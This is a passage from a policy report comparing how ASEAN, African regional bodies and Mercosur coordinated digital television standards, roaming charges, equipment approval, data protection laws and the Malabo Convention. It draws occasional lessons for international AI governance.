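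The offers that Badillo Matos collected were generous but conditional. Japan's state-owned international bank lent $30 million through a bank in Peru and $40 million through one in Chile, in both cases to pay for Japanese television equipment. Brazil promised Peru $500 million in credit. Japan gave transmitters or studio equipment to public broadcasters in several countries. The European side proposed research funding, loans from the European Investment Bank and investment by Nokia, and the American embassy in Brasília described $150 million as only part of a possible package. According to the American embassy in Santiago, Argentina's and Peru's decisions to join Brazil also influenced Chile, as much as technical factors did.

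Uruguay is the most instructive case because it switched standards. President Tabaré Vázquez's government chose DVB-T in August 2007 after a year's evaluation and with strong support from the European Commission, as TV Technology's *Uruguay adopts DVB-T and DVB-H standards* reported. By 2010 every country bordering Uruguay had chosen the Brazilian version of ISDB-T, and that December Vázquez's successor, José Mujica, announced that Uruguay would adopt it too.

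Accounts of why Uruguay changed standards differ. Brazil had offered to invest $40 million, but Uruguay's ministers said the investment had not decided the matter and cited "geopolitical conviction" and deeper integration with Brazil and the region. Carlos Fructuoso, who ran Brazil's main transmitter manufacturer, told Santa that Europe had promised large investments and never delivered them. His account needs some caution because he was selling the rival system, but the European Union's delegation responded to the decision only by expressing regret and noting that 133 countries used DVB-T. The change was also easier because Uruguay had built so little. Its public broadcaster started regular digital transmissions in Montevideo only in August 2012, using equipment donated by Japan (Forrester (2012), in *Uruguay starts ISDB-T transmissions*).

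Colombia was the only South American country in Santa's survey to stay with the European standard. A member of its television commission said a change was impossible because private channels had already installed transmitters that reached a quarter of the population. The official also admitted that Colombians near a border would lose the neighbouring country's channels. It is much harder for a government to abandon a standard once broadcasters have bought equipment than while the standard exists only in a decree.

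All of Mercosur's members ended up with the same system, a better result than in ASEAN or SADC. They did so through national decrees and bilateral deals, and made little use of the bloc's slow procedure for incorporating rules. The weakness of this route is that Brazil can also change systems by decree. In August 2025 its government signed a decree for a successor called TV 3.0, and the communications minister promised a service by June 2026, according to Correio Braziliense (2025). The new system takes much of its transmission technology from the American ATSC 3.0, so Brazil's neighbours will have to decide again whether to follow.

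### The June 2015 deadline

Under the Geneva agreement, analogue stations could no longer claim protection from a neighbouring country's digital signals after 17 June 2015, though many African states had five more years for one of the older frequency bands. No authority could fine a government for missing the date, but governments had reason to switch because of the prospect of interference and the money to be made by selling the vacated frequencies to mobile operators.

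SADC set itself an earlier deadline, the end of 2013. Even DVB, which had good reason to be optimistic, called that "very ambitious". By most counts, fewer than ten African states had finished the switch by June 2015. Mauritius, Rwanda and Tanzania were among the early ones. Kenya switched that year, after its three largest private broadcasters were off the air for almost three weeks in a dispute with the regulator.

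The number of countries that have completed the switch to digital television depends on what counts as complete, since governments have declared success when the main cities had changed over but rural transmitters had not. The largest markets, Nigeria and South Africa, had clearly not finished, as both were still broadcasting in analogue in 2025. In March of that year, a South African court suspended the government's latest switch-off date days before it was due, while poor households were still waiting for subsidised set-top boxes.

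African governments did much better at negotiating frequencies, which was work between engineers. The African Telecommunications Union, a specialised agency in Nairobi through which most of the continent's governments prepare common positions for ITU conferences, helped to organise a series of frequency negotiations with the ITU from 2011. By 2013, sub-Saharan states had revised their part of the Geneva plan so that mobile operators could use two bands that television would leave. Analogue transmitters continued to occupy much of that spectrum for years afterwards. Unlike a switch-off, the frequency agreement did not require households to buy anything.

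### Approving equipment once for several countries

Before a company sells a phone or a router, the regulator usually wants proof that the device is electrically safe, stays within its permitted frequencies, does not interfere with other equipment and works with the public network. A manufacturer selling across ASEAN could pay for much the same tests ten times. The ASEAN Telecommunication Regulators' Council drew up a mutual recognition arrangement to reduce this duplication.

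Under the arrangement, a regulator can agree to accept test reports from approved laboratories in another member state. It can also agree to accept the other country's certificates, in which case it need not review the reports itself. Each country keeps its own technical rules, so a Malaysian laboratory testing a router for sale in Singapore would test it against Singapore's requirements. Members choose whether to take part, at which level and with whom, so a certificate from one member is not valid in all the others. Singapore takes part and has laboratories that others can rely on. A poorer member may be able to accept foreign reports but have no accredited laboratory to offer in return.

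The design would suit AI testing fairly well, because few ASEAN members are likely to have their own evaluators. Laos, for example, could set its own conditions and accept a test report from a laboratory in Singapore. However, telecommunications regulators could draw on long international experience in accrediting laboratories and measuring radio emissions, whereas frontier AI evaluators have no equally settled tests for whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

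Mercosur has nothing comparable for telecommunications equipment. Its communications working group, Subgroup No. 1, has four commissions, which cover post, broadcasting, radio frequencies and public telecommunications services. According to the minutes of the last commission's October 2025 meeting, Mercosur's *LXVI Reunião Ordinária da Comissão Temática de Serviços Públicos de Telecomunicações* (2025), its work on equipment approval consisted of a presentation by Brazil of a flowchart of its certification procedure, followed by questions from the other delegations. The commission also collected six statistical indicators and approved a draft recommendation on a cybersecurity guide, after removing references to Brazilian regulations from a document Brazil had written.

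The working group has had more solid success in coordinating transmitters near borders. A Mercosur resolution of April 2023 lists the older television stations that new mobile networks must not interfere with. Two of them, at Colón in Argentina and Paysandú in Uruguay, are about twelve kilometres apart on opposite sides of a river, and their frequencies overlap. Colón's signal is polarised horizontally and Paysandú's vertically, which helps an aerial pick out the right one.

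Nobody seems to have objected to this list, but Uruguay still missed the deadline for incorporating it into national law. The resolution gave members until 9 January 2024. Uruguay incorporated it more than ten months late, on 27 November 2024, in a decree in which the Ministerio de Industria, Energía y Minería (2024) found no conflict with Uruguayan law. Late incorporation is therefore poor evidence that a government disliked what it had signed.

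### Roaming charges

When a traveller uses a phone abroad, the local network bills the traveller's home company, which passes the cost on with a margin. Companies have little reason to lower the price, since most travellers choose a phone plan for other reasons. Some African governments also taxed incoming international calls. A regional agreement on roaming therefore takes revenue from companies and perhaps from the treasury, and benefits travellers and traders, who are rarely organised.

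The best result came from the East African Community, another of the AU's regional partners. Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda launched their One Network Area in late 2014, and South Sudan joined them. They capped calls within the area at ten US cents a minute, ended charges for receiving calls while roaming and exempted regional traffic from their surcharges on international calls. Regulators reported that traffic multiplied within months. Some of the increase was probably existing traffic, because high surcharges had encouraged operators of illegal equipment to disguise foreign calls as local ones, and the new rules brought those calls back into the official figures. Even so, the price fell for anyone with a phone, and few other agreements in this record achieved as much.

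The area's legal status is weaker than its reputation suggests. The community's ministers approved a roaming framework for all members, but national regulators have to apply it, and Tanzania and Burundi stayed out at the launch. Three governments that were ready went ahead, and they might have achieved nothing if they had waited for all the members.

West Africa relied more on binding law. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted a roaming regulation in December 2017, and its regulations apply directly in member states, without a separate national law. But operators still had to negotiate tariffs, and regulators had to enforce them. The rules have come into use slowly, between pairs of neighbours such as Ghana and Togo. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, so the regulation no longer applies to them.

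ASEAN's roaming framework is soft law that encourages regulators and companies to lower prices. Regulators in Singapore and Malaysia, which share one of the region's busiest borders, had already agreed on their own in 2011 to cut prices in two stages, by up to 30% for calls and 50% for text messages. In both ASEAN and West Africa, the clearest evidence of lower prices comes from particular pairs of countries and can't safely be generalized to either bloc as a whole.

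Mercosur's four founders signed the most demanding agreement in July 2019. Under its terms, reproduced in Presidencia de Uruguay's *Acuerdo para la Eliminación del Cobro de Cargos de Roaming Internacional* (2020), phone companies would have to charge customers travelling in another member state the same prices as at home for calls, messages and data. The agreement avoided the bloc's usual problem of waiting for every member to ratify, because it entered into force 30 days after the second ratification. But Article 6 lets a committee of the states that have ratified decide when companies must end roaming charges, so travellers can still be paying them after the agreement is in force.

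Uruguay's parliament approved the agreement in August 2020, and Paraguay ratified next. In May 2023, almost four years after signing, Argentina's ambassador and Brazil's communications minister were still agreeing to "advance towards" ending roaming charges, according to MercoPress' *Argentina and Brazil to eliminate cell phone roaming between both countries?* (2023). Argentina published its law approving the agreement in May 2024. That December, its regulator announced the end of roaming charges and withdrew the announcement within hours, as El Cronista's *Se cayó la decisión de poner fin al roaming en el Mercosur* reported. The regulator had not yet coordinated the technical details with Uruguay and Paraguay, and Brazil had not ratified the agreement (El Heraldo's *Pocas horas después de anunciar el fin del roaming celular*).

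Brazil ratified the agreement on 22 October 2025, and it took legal effect there a month later, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto nº 12.782, de 18 de dezembro de 2025* (2025). An earlier report in the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house, distinguished that date from the day roaming charges would end. At the end of 2025, more than six years after the signing, the agreement bound all four founders, but the committee still had to choose the day the charges would end. Every member could ratify an AI incident treaty with the same design, and companies might still not have to report anything.

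Technical difficulty does not explain the wait. Brazil and Chile, which is not a full member of Mercosur, included a similar rule in their bilateral trade agreement, and The Rio Times reported that the rule took effect on 25 July 2023. In 2024, Brazilians therefore had a right to pay domestic rates when visiting Chile but not neighbouring Paraguay. Argentina and Chile also have a bilateral rule, and Mercosur's telecommunications commission agreed in October 2025 to use these arrangements as its model.

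## The record on data protection: regional frameworks, national laws and the pull of EU rules

A data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. It usually requires a lawful reason for collecting the information, such as consent, lets people see and correct their records, and gives a public authority power to investigate and punish. The European Union adopted a data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it in 2018 with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Like the directive, the GDPR restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker protection, so a call centre in Manila or Dakar that wants European clients has to convince them that their customers' data will be safe.

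More than 50 of the 71 states in the three blocs now have a general data protection law. ASEAN and several African organisations have also written texts on what such laws should contain. The dates support the idea that these texts produced the laws in parts of West Africa, but hardly anywhere else.

### ASEAN's framework and model clauses

Malaysia passed its data protection law in 2010, and the Philippines and Singapore followed in 2012. ASEAN's telecommunications ministers adopted common principles in November 2016, so the bloc cannot have prompted these three laws, the region's oldest.

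ASEAN's 2016 *Framework on Personal Data Protection* sets out seven principles, which cover consent, accuracy, security, access and correction, transfers abroad, retention and accountability. Its second paragraph states that the framework records the members' intentions and "is not intended to constitute or create, obligations under domestic or international law". A government can postpone applying it by notifying the others in writing, exempt any sector, and withdraw on six months' notice. Members must settle disputes by talking to each other, without an outside tribunal.

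The ministers' 2018 framework on data governance was a work programme with four priorities and a project for each. Lim and Alfred's *Data Protection and Cybersecurity Regulation in Southeast Asia* reports that the projects produced a guide to data management for businesses, an annual forum for regulators and, in 2021, a set of model contractual clauses. A certification scheme for companies that send data across borders was still under development in July 2026.

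ASEAN's most practical work in this field is its model clauses, which are ready-written contract terms that a company can use when it sends personal data to a company in another member state. ASEAN (2021) illustrates them with an invented online shop in Singapore that hires a Malaysian courier to deliver an order to a customer in Malaysia. The courier needs the customer's name, phone number and address, so the shop puts the clauses into their contract. The shop promises that it collected the details lawfully, and the courier promises to use them only as the shop instructs and to keep them secure. Before passing the parcel to a subcontractor, the courier must tell the shop, allow time for an objection and bind the subcontractor to the same terms. It must also report any leak to the shop and return or erase the data when the contract ends. If the courier breaks these terms, the shop can stop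 sending data and may eventually end the contract.

These promises are enforceable because they are part of a commercial contract, governed by the law of whichever member state the parties choose. ASEAN has no role once the companies have signed. The protection also depends on which terms the companies keep, since the shop's right to inspect the courier's premises is optional. The introduction to the clauses mentions reporting leaks to the authorities as well, but the clause for contractors such as the courier requires them to tell only the other company.

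Evidence of uptake comes almost entirely from regulators. Thailand's data transfer rules name the clauses as a lawful method, and Malaysia's 2025 guidelines accept them, according to OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*. Lim and Alfred add that authorities in Singapore, the Philippines and Indonesia have recognised them. Singapore's regulator published four clarifications and amendments to fit the clauses to Singaporean law (Global Compliance News' *Adopting the ASEAN Model Contractual Clauses for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2021)). Regulatory recognition doesn't show how many companies use the clauses, and this is hard to find out because commercial contracts are private and companies do not have to register them.

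The clauses probably spread among regulators because they required so little of governments. The ITU's description of the project lists as a benefit that members did not need to change their laws. Lim and Alfred point out that companies may also rewrite the ASEAN clauses, but must use the EU's equivalent word for word. ASEAN has since published guides comparing its clauses with the EU's and, in January 2025, with those of a network of Ibero-American data regulators, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Ministers adopted guide on Association of Southeast Asian Nations and Ibero-American* (2025).

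Members that passed laws after 2016 did not all adopt the openness that the framework promised. Thailand passed a law in 2019, Indonesia in 2022 and Brunei in 2025, and Viet Nam replaced a 2023 decree with a full law that took effect in January 2026. The OECD groups Thailand with Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, which let companies send data abroad under published conditions. It found that Brunei, Indonesia and Viet Nam rely more on case-by-case approval by officials. Members also passed more rules that require companies to keep data inside the country. The OECD counted two in 2012 and twelve in 2023, ten of them of the strictest kind. It regards these rules as barriers to trade, though a government worried about foreign surveillance may see them differently. Either way, they are hard to reconcile with a framework whose signatories undertook to facilitate "the free flow of information"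 among themselves.

### West Africa's binding act and the softer African texts

ECOWAS, the West African community, made data protection a legal duty in an act that its leaders adopted in February 2010. Under Article 2, each member state "shall establish a legal framework" for the privacy of personal data. The act lists the powers that a national authority should have, including inspections, fines and the approval of transfers abroad, but it is less firm about whether the authority must exist. Article 14 of ECOWAS (2010) first requires every member to establish one, then provides that any state without one "shall be encouraged" to do so.

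Cape Verde, Burkina Faso, Senegal and Benin had data protection laws before the act. Ghana followed in 2012, Côte d'Ivoire and Mali in 2013, and others over the next decade. Nigeria, by far the largest member, relied on a 2019 regulation from its information technology agency, so in 2021 the Nigerian lawyer Olumide Babalola sued the government in the ECOWAS Court of Justice, asking the judges to order it to pass a comprehensive law.

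The Court ruled in March 2023 that Nigeria had already complied. Babalola, in *The Sweet and Sour Parts of the ECOWAS Court's Decision*, quotes the judgment as holding that the regulation was a "framework" within the meaning of the act, and that the scope of protection and the available remedies mattered more than whether parliament had passed a single statute. The judges also commended Nigeria for creating a data protection bureau and introducing a bill since the case began. Babalola feared that the ruling would make the government complacent, but Nigeria enacted the law that June. The case may have led the government to act sooner, although the bill also had strong support from Nigerian regulators and foreign lenders.

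The suit failed, but it showed that a private citizen could do something not possible in ASEAN or Mercosur, which was to take their own government to a regional court for failing to carry out a regional rule on technology and get a decision on the merits. However, the court could do little if a government lost and then did nothing. Agelebe (2020), in *Implementation of the ECOWAS Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection*, argues that ECOWAS looks supranational but lacks the institutions to make its laws enforceable across its members.

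ECOWAS leaders adopted a revised data protection act on 19 July 2026, according to ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2026). Lukanda (2026), in *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework*, describes the original act as modelled on the EU's 1995 directive and the revision as drawing on the GDPR. The new act makes transfers within the region easier, tightens the conditions for sending data outside Africa and gives people rights to erase or move their data, comparable to the European ones. Members still have to implement it nationally. Like the roaming regulation, it does not cover Burkina Faso, Mali or Niger, though all three already had national data protection laws.

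Southern Africa chose a weaker instrument, the SADC model law of 2013, a draft statute that parliaments can copy, amend or ignore. The European Commission helped pay for the project that produced it. Mauritius, Angola and Lesotho already had data protection laws, and South Africa's was well advanced. Botswana passed one in 2018 and Zambia and Zimbabwe in 2021, while Namibia and Mozambique still had only drafts in early 2026. The gap of five to ten years suggests that the model law did not make governments want to legislate, though officials could still take wording from it when they wrote their bills.

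The AU Data Policy Framework of 2022 recommends that members set up independent regulators, make their rules compatible and let data move within Africa, but it creates no legal duty. By then, most AU members had already passed data protection laws, and the AU's treaty on the subject, the Malabo Convention, was not yet in force. *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, a survey of seven countries by the privacy think tank FPF, calls the influence of Africa's regional communities on national laws "historically minimal". It also notes that Mauritius intends to align its rules with the AU framework while pursuing recognition by the EU, so governments need not choose between the two.

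### Mercosur's members and the EU's adequacy decisions

Mercosur has no common data protection law. Argentina passed its own in 2000, Uruguay in 2008 and Brazil in 2018. Paraguay passed a general law only in late 2025, and Bolivia still has none. But the three earliest laws closely resemble one another because their drafters all worked from European models.

Their governments also wanted an adequacy decision, which is a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's (White & Case, *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil*, 2026). Companies in a country with an adequacy decision can receive European data without special contract clauses. For a firm in Buenos Aires that processes payrolls for Spanish clients, this saves legal fees on every contract and gives the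 clients one less reason to hire a competitor in Poland.

Argentina obtained its EU adequacy decision in June 2003, less than three years after passing its data protection law. Uruguay obtained one in August 2012, four years after passing its own. The Commission reviewed its older decisions in January 2024 and kept both. Brazil waited longest, more than seven years after passing its law. The Commission opened the procedure in September 2025, and the EU and Brazil recognised each other's rules on 26 and 27 January 2026 (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). The Commission will review the decision after four years. Duball, in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, describes it as part of a wider trade partnership between the EU and Latin American countries, which may help to explain the delay.

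Three of Mercosur's five members have thus met the same outside standard without a regional body having to write one. But their arrangements with the EU remain separate. Each covers data moving between one country and the EU, so a company sending data from Argentina to Brazil still has to follow Argentine rules on transfers. Mercosur's members have similar laws but not a common market for data.

### Laws, authorities and penalties

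It is easier to count data protection laws than to measure their enforcement. An authority needs staff and a budget to enforce them, and a published penalty is evidence that it has used its powers at least once.

| Bloc | Members | General law | Working authority | At least one published penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | 11 | 7 | 4 to 6 | At least 3 |
| African Union | 55 | 44 or 45 | 37 to 39 | At least 4 |
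| Mercosur | 5 | 3, plus Paraguay's new law | 3 | 3 |

The seven ASEAN members with general data protection laws are Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. Laos has a narrower law on electronic data. Myanmar's 2017 privacy law is mainly about surveillance, and its military government suspended key sections of it in 2021. Cambodia was still holding workshops on a draft law in August 2026, according to its telecommunications ministry (*Ministry of Post and Telecommunications holds Validation Workshop on the Draft Law*, 2026). Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand have data protection authorities with a track record. Brunei has given the role to its telecommunications regulator and Viet Nam to its Ministry of Public Security, and both are at an early stage. Indonesia's law took full effect in October 2024, but the OECD found that the government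 had still not set up an authority by December 2025.

The African figures come from two counts that nearly agree. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from a Kenyan university research centre, lists 44 countries with laws and 37 with working authorities as of April 2026. A company report covered that month in WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) gives 45 and 39. Neither total is exact, and CIPIT's 44 countries with a law and seven without add up to only 51 of the 54 states on its dashboard. Some of the laws are also too new to have had much effect, such as those passed by Djibouti, The Gambia and Burundi between June 2025 and January 2026 (MyJoyOnline, 2026). Both counts still imply that six or seven African states have a law but no working authority to enforce it.

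Penalties are harder to count because many authorities do not publish their decisions, so the totals in the last column are minimums. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda have all imposed penalties. WeeTracker reports that Uganda obtained its first criminal conviction for a data protection offence in July 2025, when a court imprisoned a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent. In ASEAN, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have imposed penalties. All three Mercosur members with older laws have issued fines.

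A single penalty can also mean very little. Singapore fined two health organisations a total of S$1 million after hackers stole 1.5 million patients' records in 2018. Brazil's authority issued its first fines in 2023, five years after the law passed, and they totalled R$14,400 (about $3,000) for a small telemarketing company. A simple count of African laws would have included Seychelles' data protection act for two decades, although the country passed it in the early 2000s and, as FPF notes, never implemented it before replacing it in 2023.

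### Nigeria against Meta

The largest African case began in 2021, when WhatsApp, which is owned by the American company Meta, told users outside Europe that they had to accept a new privacy policy to keep using the service. The policy included sharing some data with other Meta companies. Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator investigated for three years with help from the country's data protection officials. In July 2024 it found that Meta and WhatsApp had broken consumer protection and data privacy law and imposed a $220 million penalty, according to a client summary by the law firm Templars.

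The regulator objected that Nigerians had no genuine choice, and that Meta gave them less control over their data than it gave people in Europe. European law mattered here because it showed that the company could offer better terms, not because of market access. The regulator used this to argue that Nigerians deserved better terms too.

Meta appealed, and a tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025. Nigeria's data protection commission had meanwhile fined the company another $32.8 million over its advertising and ordered it to get approval before sending Nigerians' data abroad. Meta told a court that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. It stayed, and settled with the commission in October 2025.

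This is encouraging evidence that a state without a large technology company of its own can discipline a foreign one. But Nigeria has more than 200 million people and tens of millions of Meta's users, so carrying out the threat to leave would have cost Meta a good deal. Togo or Sierra Leone could not count on Meta staying. The ECOWAS act also had little to do with the result. The regulator that imposed the larger penalty relied on Nigerian law, mainly a 2018 competition and consumer statute, and acted without the other ECOWAS members. Small states could in principle make up for their size by investigating a company together. This is the strongest practical argument for a regional authority, but no African or Southeast Asian bloc has one.

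### How much the EU explains

If access to the European market drove these laws, they should have followed changes in EU rules, governments should have asked for adequacy, and the countries that sell most services to Europe should have moved first. Mauritius fits this pattern closely. It wanted to attract outsourced office work, mostly from Europe. According to FPF, it passed a law in 2004 under the influence of the EU directive, amended it twice to improve its chances of adequacy and replaced it in 2017. Argentina and Uruguay also fit, and both received adequacy decisions, but Mauritius did not. When the Commission recognised Brazil, it had made 16 other adequacy decisions, by Duball's count, none for an African or Southeast Asian state.

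The number of African countries with data protection laws rose faster after the GDPR took effect. AlgeriaTech counts about 20 by 2017 and 36 by 2023. The site is not a strong source for exact numbers, but other counts show the same trend. However, mobile money, digital lending and national identity schemes were spreading across Africa in the same years, and each gave governments domestic reasons to regulate personal data.

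Several cases fit the explanation badly. Paraguay, which borders Argentina, went more than two decades after the EU's adequacy decision for Argentina without passing a general data protection law. Singapore never sought adequacy, and ASEAN's framework draws its principles from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes the United States. Brunei's 2025 law looks much more like Singapore's than like the GDPR, because it exempts public agencies and sets rules on when an organisation may presume consent. Viet Nam has made sending data abroad harder, which is difficult to explain as an effort to attract European clients.

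Cambodia's draft data privacy law shows that a resemblance to European law can be misleading. Aw and O'Leary (2025), in *Cambodia moves to enact comprehensive data privacy law*, found that the draft borrows much of its structure from the EU, but the OECD understands the circulated version to ban sending personal data abroad. A government can copy the GDPR's definitions and headings to save its lawyers time and still write rules that would keep it from gaining an EU adequacy decision. The EU therefore influences the text of more laws than the pull of its market would explain.

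West Africa offers the strongest evidence that a regional body influenced national laws. Around 2020, when 25 African countries had data protection laws, Hogan Lovells' *Overview of data protection laws in Africa* found that two-thirds of ECOWAS members had them, or about 10 of 15, compared with 15 of the other 39 African countries. Four of the ten had legislated before the ECOWAS act, but six of the remaining eleven is still a higher rate than elsewhere on the continent. Part of the difference may come from France's data regulator, which promoted such laws in French-speaking countries. The ECOWAS act also followed the EU directive, so ECOWAS was passing on European rules as much as competing with them.

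On balance, the EU did more than ASEAN, the AU or Mercosur to shape what national laws contain, and its market gave a few governments a strong reason to pass them. Other governments acted mostly for domestic reasons. The Commission reviews its adequacy decisions and can withdraw them, so a government that has one risks losing it if its standards slip. No regional text creates a comparable incentive. The EU's AI Act includes no equivalent finding for whole countries, so a parliament that copied it would get a ready-made text but no general right for its companies to enter the European market.

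## The Malabo Convention followed from draft to enforcement

The Malabo Convention, formally the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, is the African Union's binding treaty on personal data, cybersecurity, cybercrime and online trade. Leaders adopted it on 27 June 2014 at a summit in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. It is a useful precedent for an AI treaty because it gave duties to ministries similar to those that would carry out an AI treaty, and because the AU published the date each government accepted it.

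### Twelve years from draft to entry into force

African communications ministers called for common cyber legislation in November 2009, and heads of state endorsed the idea in early 2010. The AU Commission and the UN Economic Commission for Africa then wrote the *Draft African Union Convention on the Establishment of a Credible Legal Framework* (January 2011), which already covered electronic commerce, personal data, cybersecurity and cybercrime. According to Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024), ministers endorsed a version in Khartoum in 2012, consultations followed, and the justice ministers cleared the legal text in 2014.

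Under Article 36, the convention entered into force 30 days after the fifteenth government deposited its ratification with the Commission. Until then it did not bind even the governments that had ratified it. The deposits in the table come from the AU's status list, African Union (2024).

| Stage | Date | Time since the draft | Deposits | Share of 55 members bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | January 2011 | – | 0 | 0% |
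| Adoption | 27 June 2014 | 3 years 6 months | 0 | 0% |
| First deposit (Senegal) | 16 August 2016 | 5 years 7 months | 1 | 0% |
| Fifteenth deposit (Mauritania) | 9 May 2023 | 12 years 4 months | 15 | 0% |
| Entry into force | 8 June 2023 | 12 years 5 months | 15 | 27% |
| Latest AU list | 8 July 2024 | 13 years 6 months | 16 | 29% |

Negotiation took about three and a half years and ratification almost nine. Five years after adoption, only five governments had deposited their ratifications. The low threshold for entry into force makes ratification look more successful than it was, since the convention would still not be in force if it had required a simple majority of members, 28.

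### Who is in and who is out

São Tomé and Príncipe became the sixteenth party in February 2024. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still counted 16 in October 2025. Droitnumerique.cd's *News Juritech* (2025) reported that the Democratic Republic of Congo had ratified in June 2025, more than two years after a decree-law authorised it to. But a state becomes a party only when it deposits its ratification document. Cape Verde ratified in November 2020 and did not deposit its document until February 2022.

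Youth Democracy Cohort, which favours ratification, gives a figure of 20 ratifications for 2026, but the AU's list does not support it. Dated deposits confirm 16, and 17 is plausible. The AU's general table of treaties, *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, still shows no date of entry into force for the Malabo Convention, although it has entries updated as recently as June 2026.

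Most of Africa's largest economies are not parties to the convention. Nigeria and South Africa have signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, Algeria, Morocco, Ethiopia and Kenya have neither signed nor ratified. Equatorial Guinea, which hosted the summit, has not signed either. The largest economies among the parties are Angola, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force* questioned whether the convention could regulate cybersecurity for the whole continent without the big states.

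Kenya's Cabinet approved accession to the Malabo Convention in 2025, and the data protection regulator consulted ministries, companies and the public from 18 September to 6 October that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner closes consultation on accession* (2025). Parliament must act next, but on 20 August 2026 the National Assembly's *Sessional Papers/Treaties/Protocols Tracker 2026* (2026) did not include the convention among its 76 items. It did list a rival treaty, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the government had tabled on 2 July and which had gone to committee. Kenya can process AU treaties when it chooses to. In April 2023 its parliament received one on cross-border cooperation, also adopted in Malabo on 27 June 2014, and approved it a year later. At that pace Kenya would not join the Malabo Convention before the second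 half of 2027.

### What the parties promised

The convention (African Union, 2014) has 38 articles. Its chapter on electronic transactions resembles consumer and contract law. An online seller must give its name, address and registration number and show its prices clearly. An electronic document counts as evidence on the same terms as paper if a court can tell who wrote it and that nobody has altered it. Companies need the recipient's prior consent to send most direct marketing.

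The data protection chapter requires each party to set up an independent authority with enough staff and money, and bars government ministers and shareholders in technology companies from being members. The authority can issue warnings, withdraw permissions and impose fines. Organisations need its authorisation before they process biometric or genetic data. Article 14 also protects people from decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, such as an automated loan refusal.

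The cybersecurity duties are much looser. Each party must have a national policy, a strategy and an institution that responds to incidents, but it chooses the measures "it deems necessary". It only has to "encourage" the creation of response teams that exchange information about threats.

The criminal provisions are more specific, requiring parties to outlaw breaking into computers, intercepting data, computer fraud, child sexual abuse images, racist material and the denial of genocide. Parties also undertake, under Article 29, to make information technology vendors have independent experts test their products for vulnerabilities and to make them tell consumers about the flaws and remedies. Few discussions of the treaty mention this duty. It would be a fairly demanding condition of sale for an AI model, and 16 African states have accepted it in principle. None of them appears to have used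 it against a large foreign developer.

No continental authority enforces the convention. Suppose a lender in Accra leaked the records of customers in Dakar. Ghana and Senegal are both parties, so each must have an authority that could investigate under its own law. If Ghana's authority did nothing, Senegal's government could negotiate with Ghana's and then try mediation or other peaceful means. The treaty gives neither the customers nor Senegal a court to go to, and no AU body could fine the lender or overrule the Ghanaian regulator. Article 32 provides for a mechanism to report regularly on each party's progress, but the AU does not appear to have published any such reports. The treaty also sets no deadline for passing laws or opening an authority, so it is hard to show that a party is late.

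### Why governments took so long

Chatham House puts much of the blame on the decision to combine three subjects in one treaty. African countries have generally legislated on cybersecurity and data protection separately, with different definitions of cybercrime and rules on evidence. A communications minister who wants to ratify the treaty therefore needs the justice, trade and interior ministries to check their laws against the text, and any of them can delay ratification.

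This is reasonable, but treaties on a single subject have not clearly done better. The AU adopted five others on the same day as the Malabo Convention in 2014. The AU's table gives a date of entry into force for only one of them, a charter on local government that took four and a half years to enter into force. The table may have missed other dates, as it missed the Malabo Convention's. In mid-2026, AU foreign ministers were still discussing how to speed up ratification of its treaties in general, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Executive Council Successfully concludes its 49th Ordinary Session*.

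Existing national laws gave some governments a reason not to ratify. *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (Naliaka, 2026) reports on a policy brief for two civil society groups, Mzalendo Trust and Oxfam Kenya, which found that a common belief that Kenya's own laws were superior had delayed accession. Yet Senegal, Mauritius, Ghana and Angola also had data protection laws years before they joined, and those laws made ratification easier because there was little left to change. An existing law can make a treaty easier to accept but also make it seem less necessary, so having one is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether a country will ratify.

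The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, offers more practical benefits. It covers only cybercrime and electronic evidence, but countries outside Europe can join, and its members include the United States, where many of the companies that hold the evidence are based. It gives a Moroccan detective who needs an American company's records a legal channel and a 24-hour contact point. Morocco joined in 2018 and has stayed out of the Malabo Convention. Kenya's parliament also received the Budapest Convention first. Countries can join both, as Senegal, Ghana, Mauritius and Cape Verde have. Competition from the Budapest Convention probably made the African treaty a lower priority without leading any country to reject it.

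A shortage of lawyers and officials was not the main obstacle to ratification, because South Africa, Egypt and Morocco, which have more of both, did not ratify before Guinea, Niger and Mozambique. Weak capacity does help explain slow paperwork after a government has decided to ratify, as in Cape Verde and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It matters more once a treaty is in force and someone has to hire inspectors.

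Civil society groups objected to parts of the draft that governments might use against their critics. The adopted text still requires parties to criminalise certain insults made through a computer, including some based on political opinion, and to let investigating judges order real-time recording of communications. Diplo's timeline includes a 2013 online petition against the convention. The petition may have contributed to the delay before adoption, but it is a poor explanation for the nine years between adoption and entry into force. Nigeria and Egypt have cybercrime laws that cover much more than attacks on computers, so they are unlikely to have stayed out because the treaty's offences were too broad. Some human rights officials now want more governments to join. allAfrica's *Gambia* reports that Janet Sallah-Njie, vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, urged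 governments to ratify the convention partly as a check on digital surveillance.

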